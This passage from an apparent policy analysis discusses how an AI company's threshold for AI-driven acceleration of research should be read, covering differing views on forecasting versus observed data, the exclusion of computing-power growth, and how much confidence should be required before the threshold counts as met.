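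The words "observes or expects" support Cotra's reading. A company whose pace is already near 2 and still rising could meet the condition by forecasting that it will soon exceed 2, without waiting for another year of data.

Kwa has a different concern, which applies even if everyone agrees on the measurement. The threshold excludes growth in computing power, which also speeds up progress. He calculates that if Anthropic's computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would be moving 5.1 times as fast by the time AI's own contribution reached 2. A threshold for AI's contribution can show when a feedback loop has begun, but a company that wants to limit the overall speed of research needs a second threshold that includes computing power.

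Anthropic could also make the existing threshold easier to apply by stating how confident it must be that the threshold has been met. If a 25% chance of a doubling were enough, for example, the threshold would probably have applied in August, when the company's central estimate was just under 2. It might not apply even now if the rule required 90% confidence.
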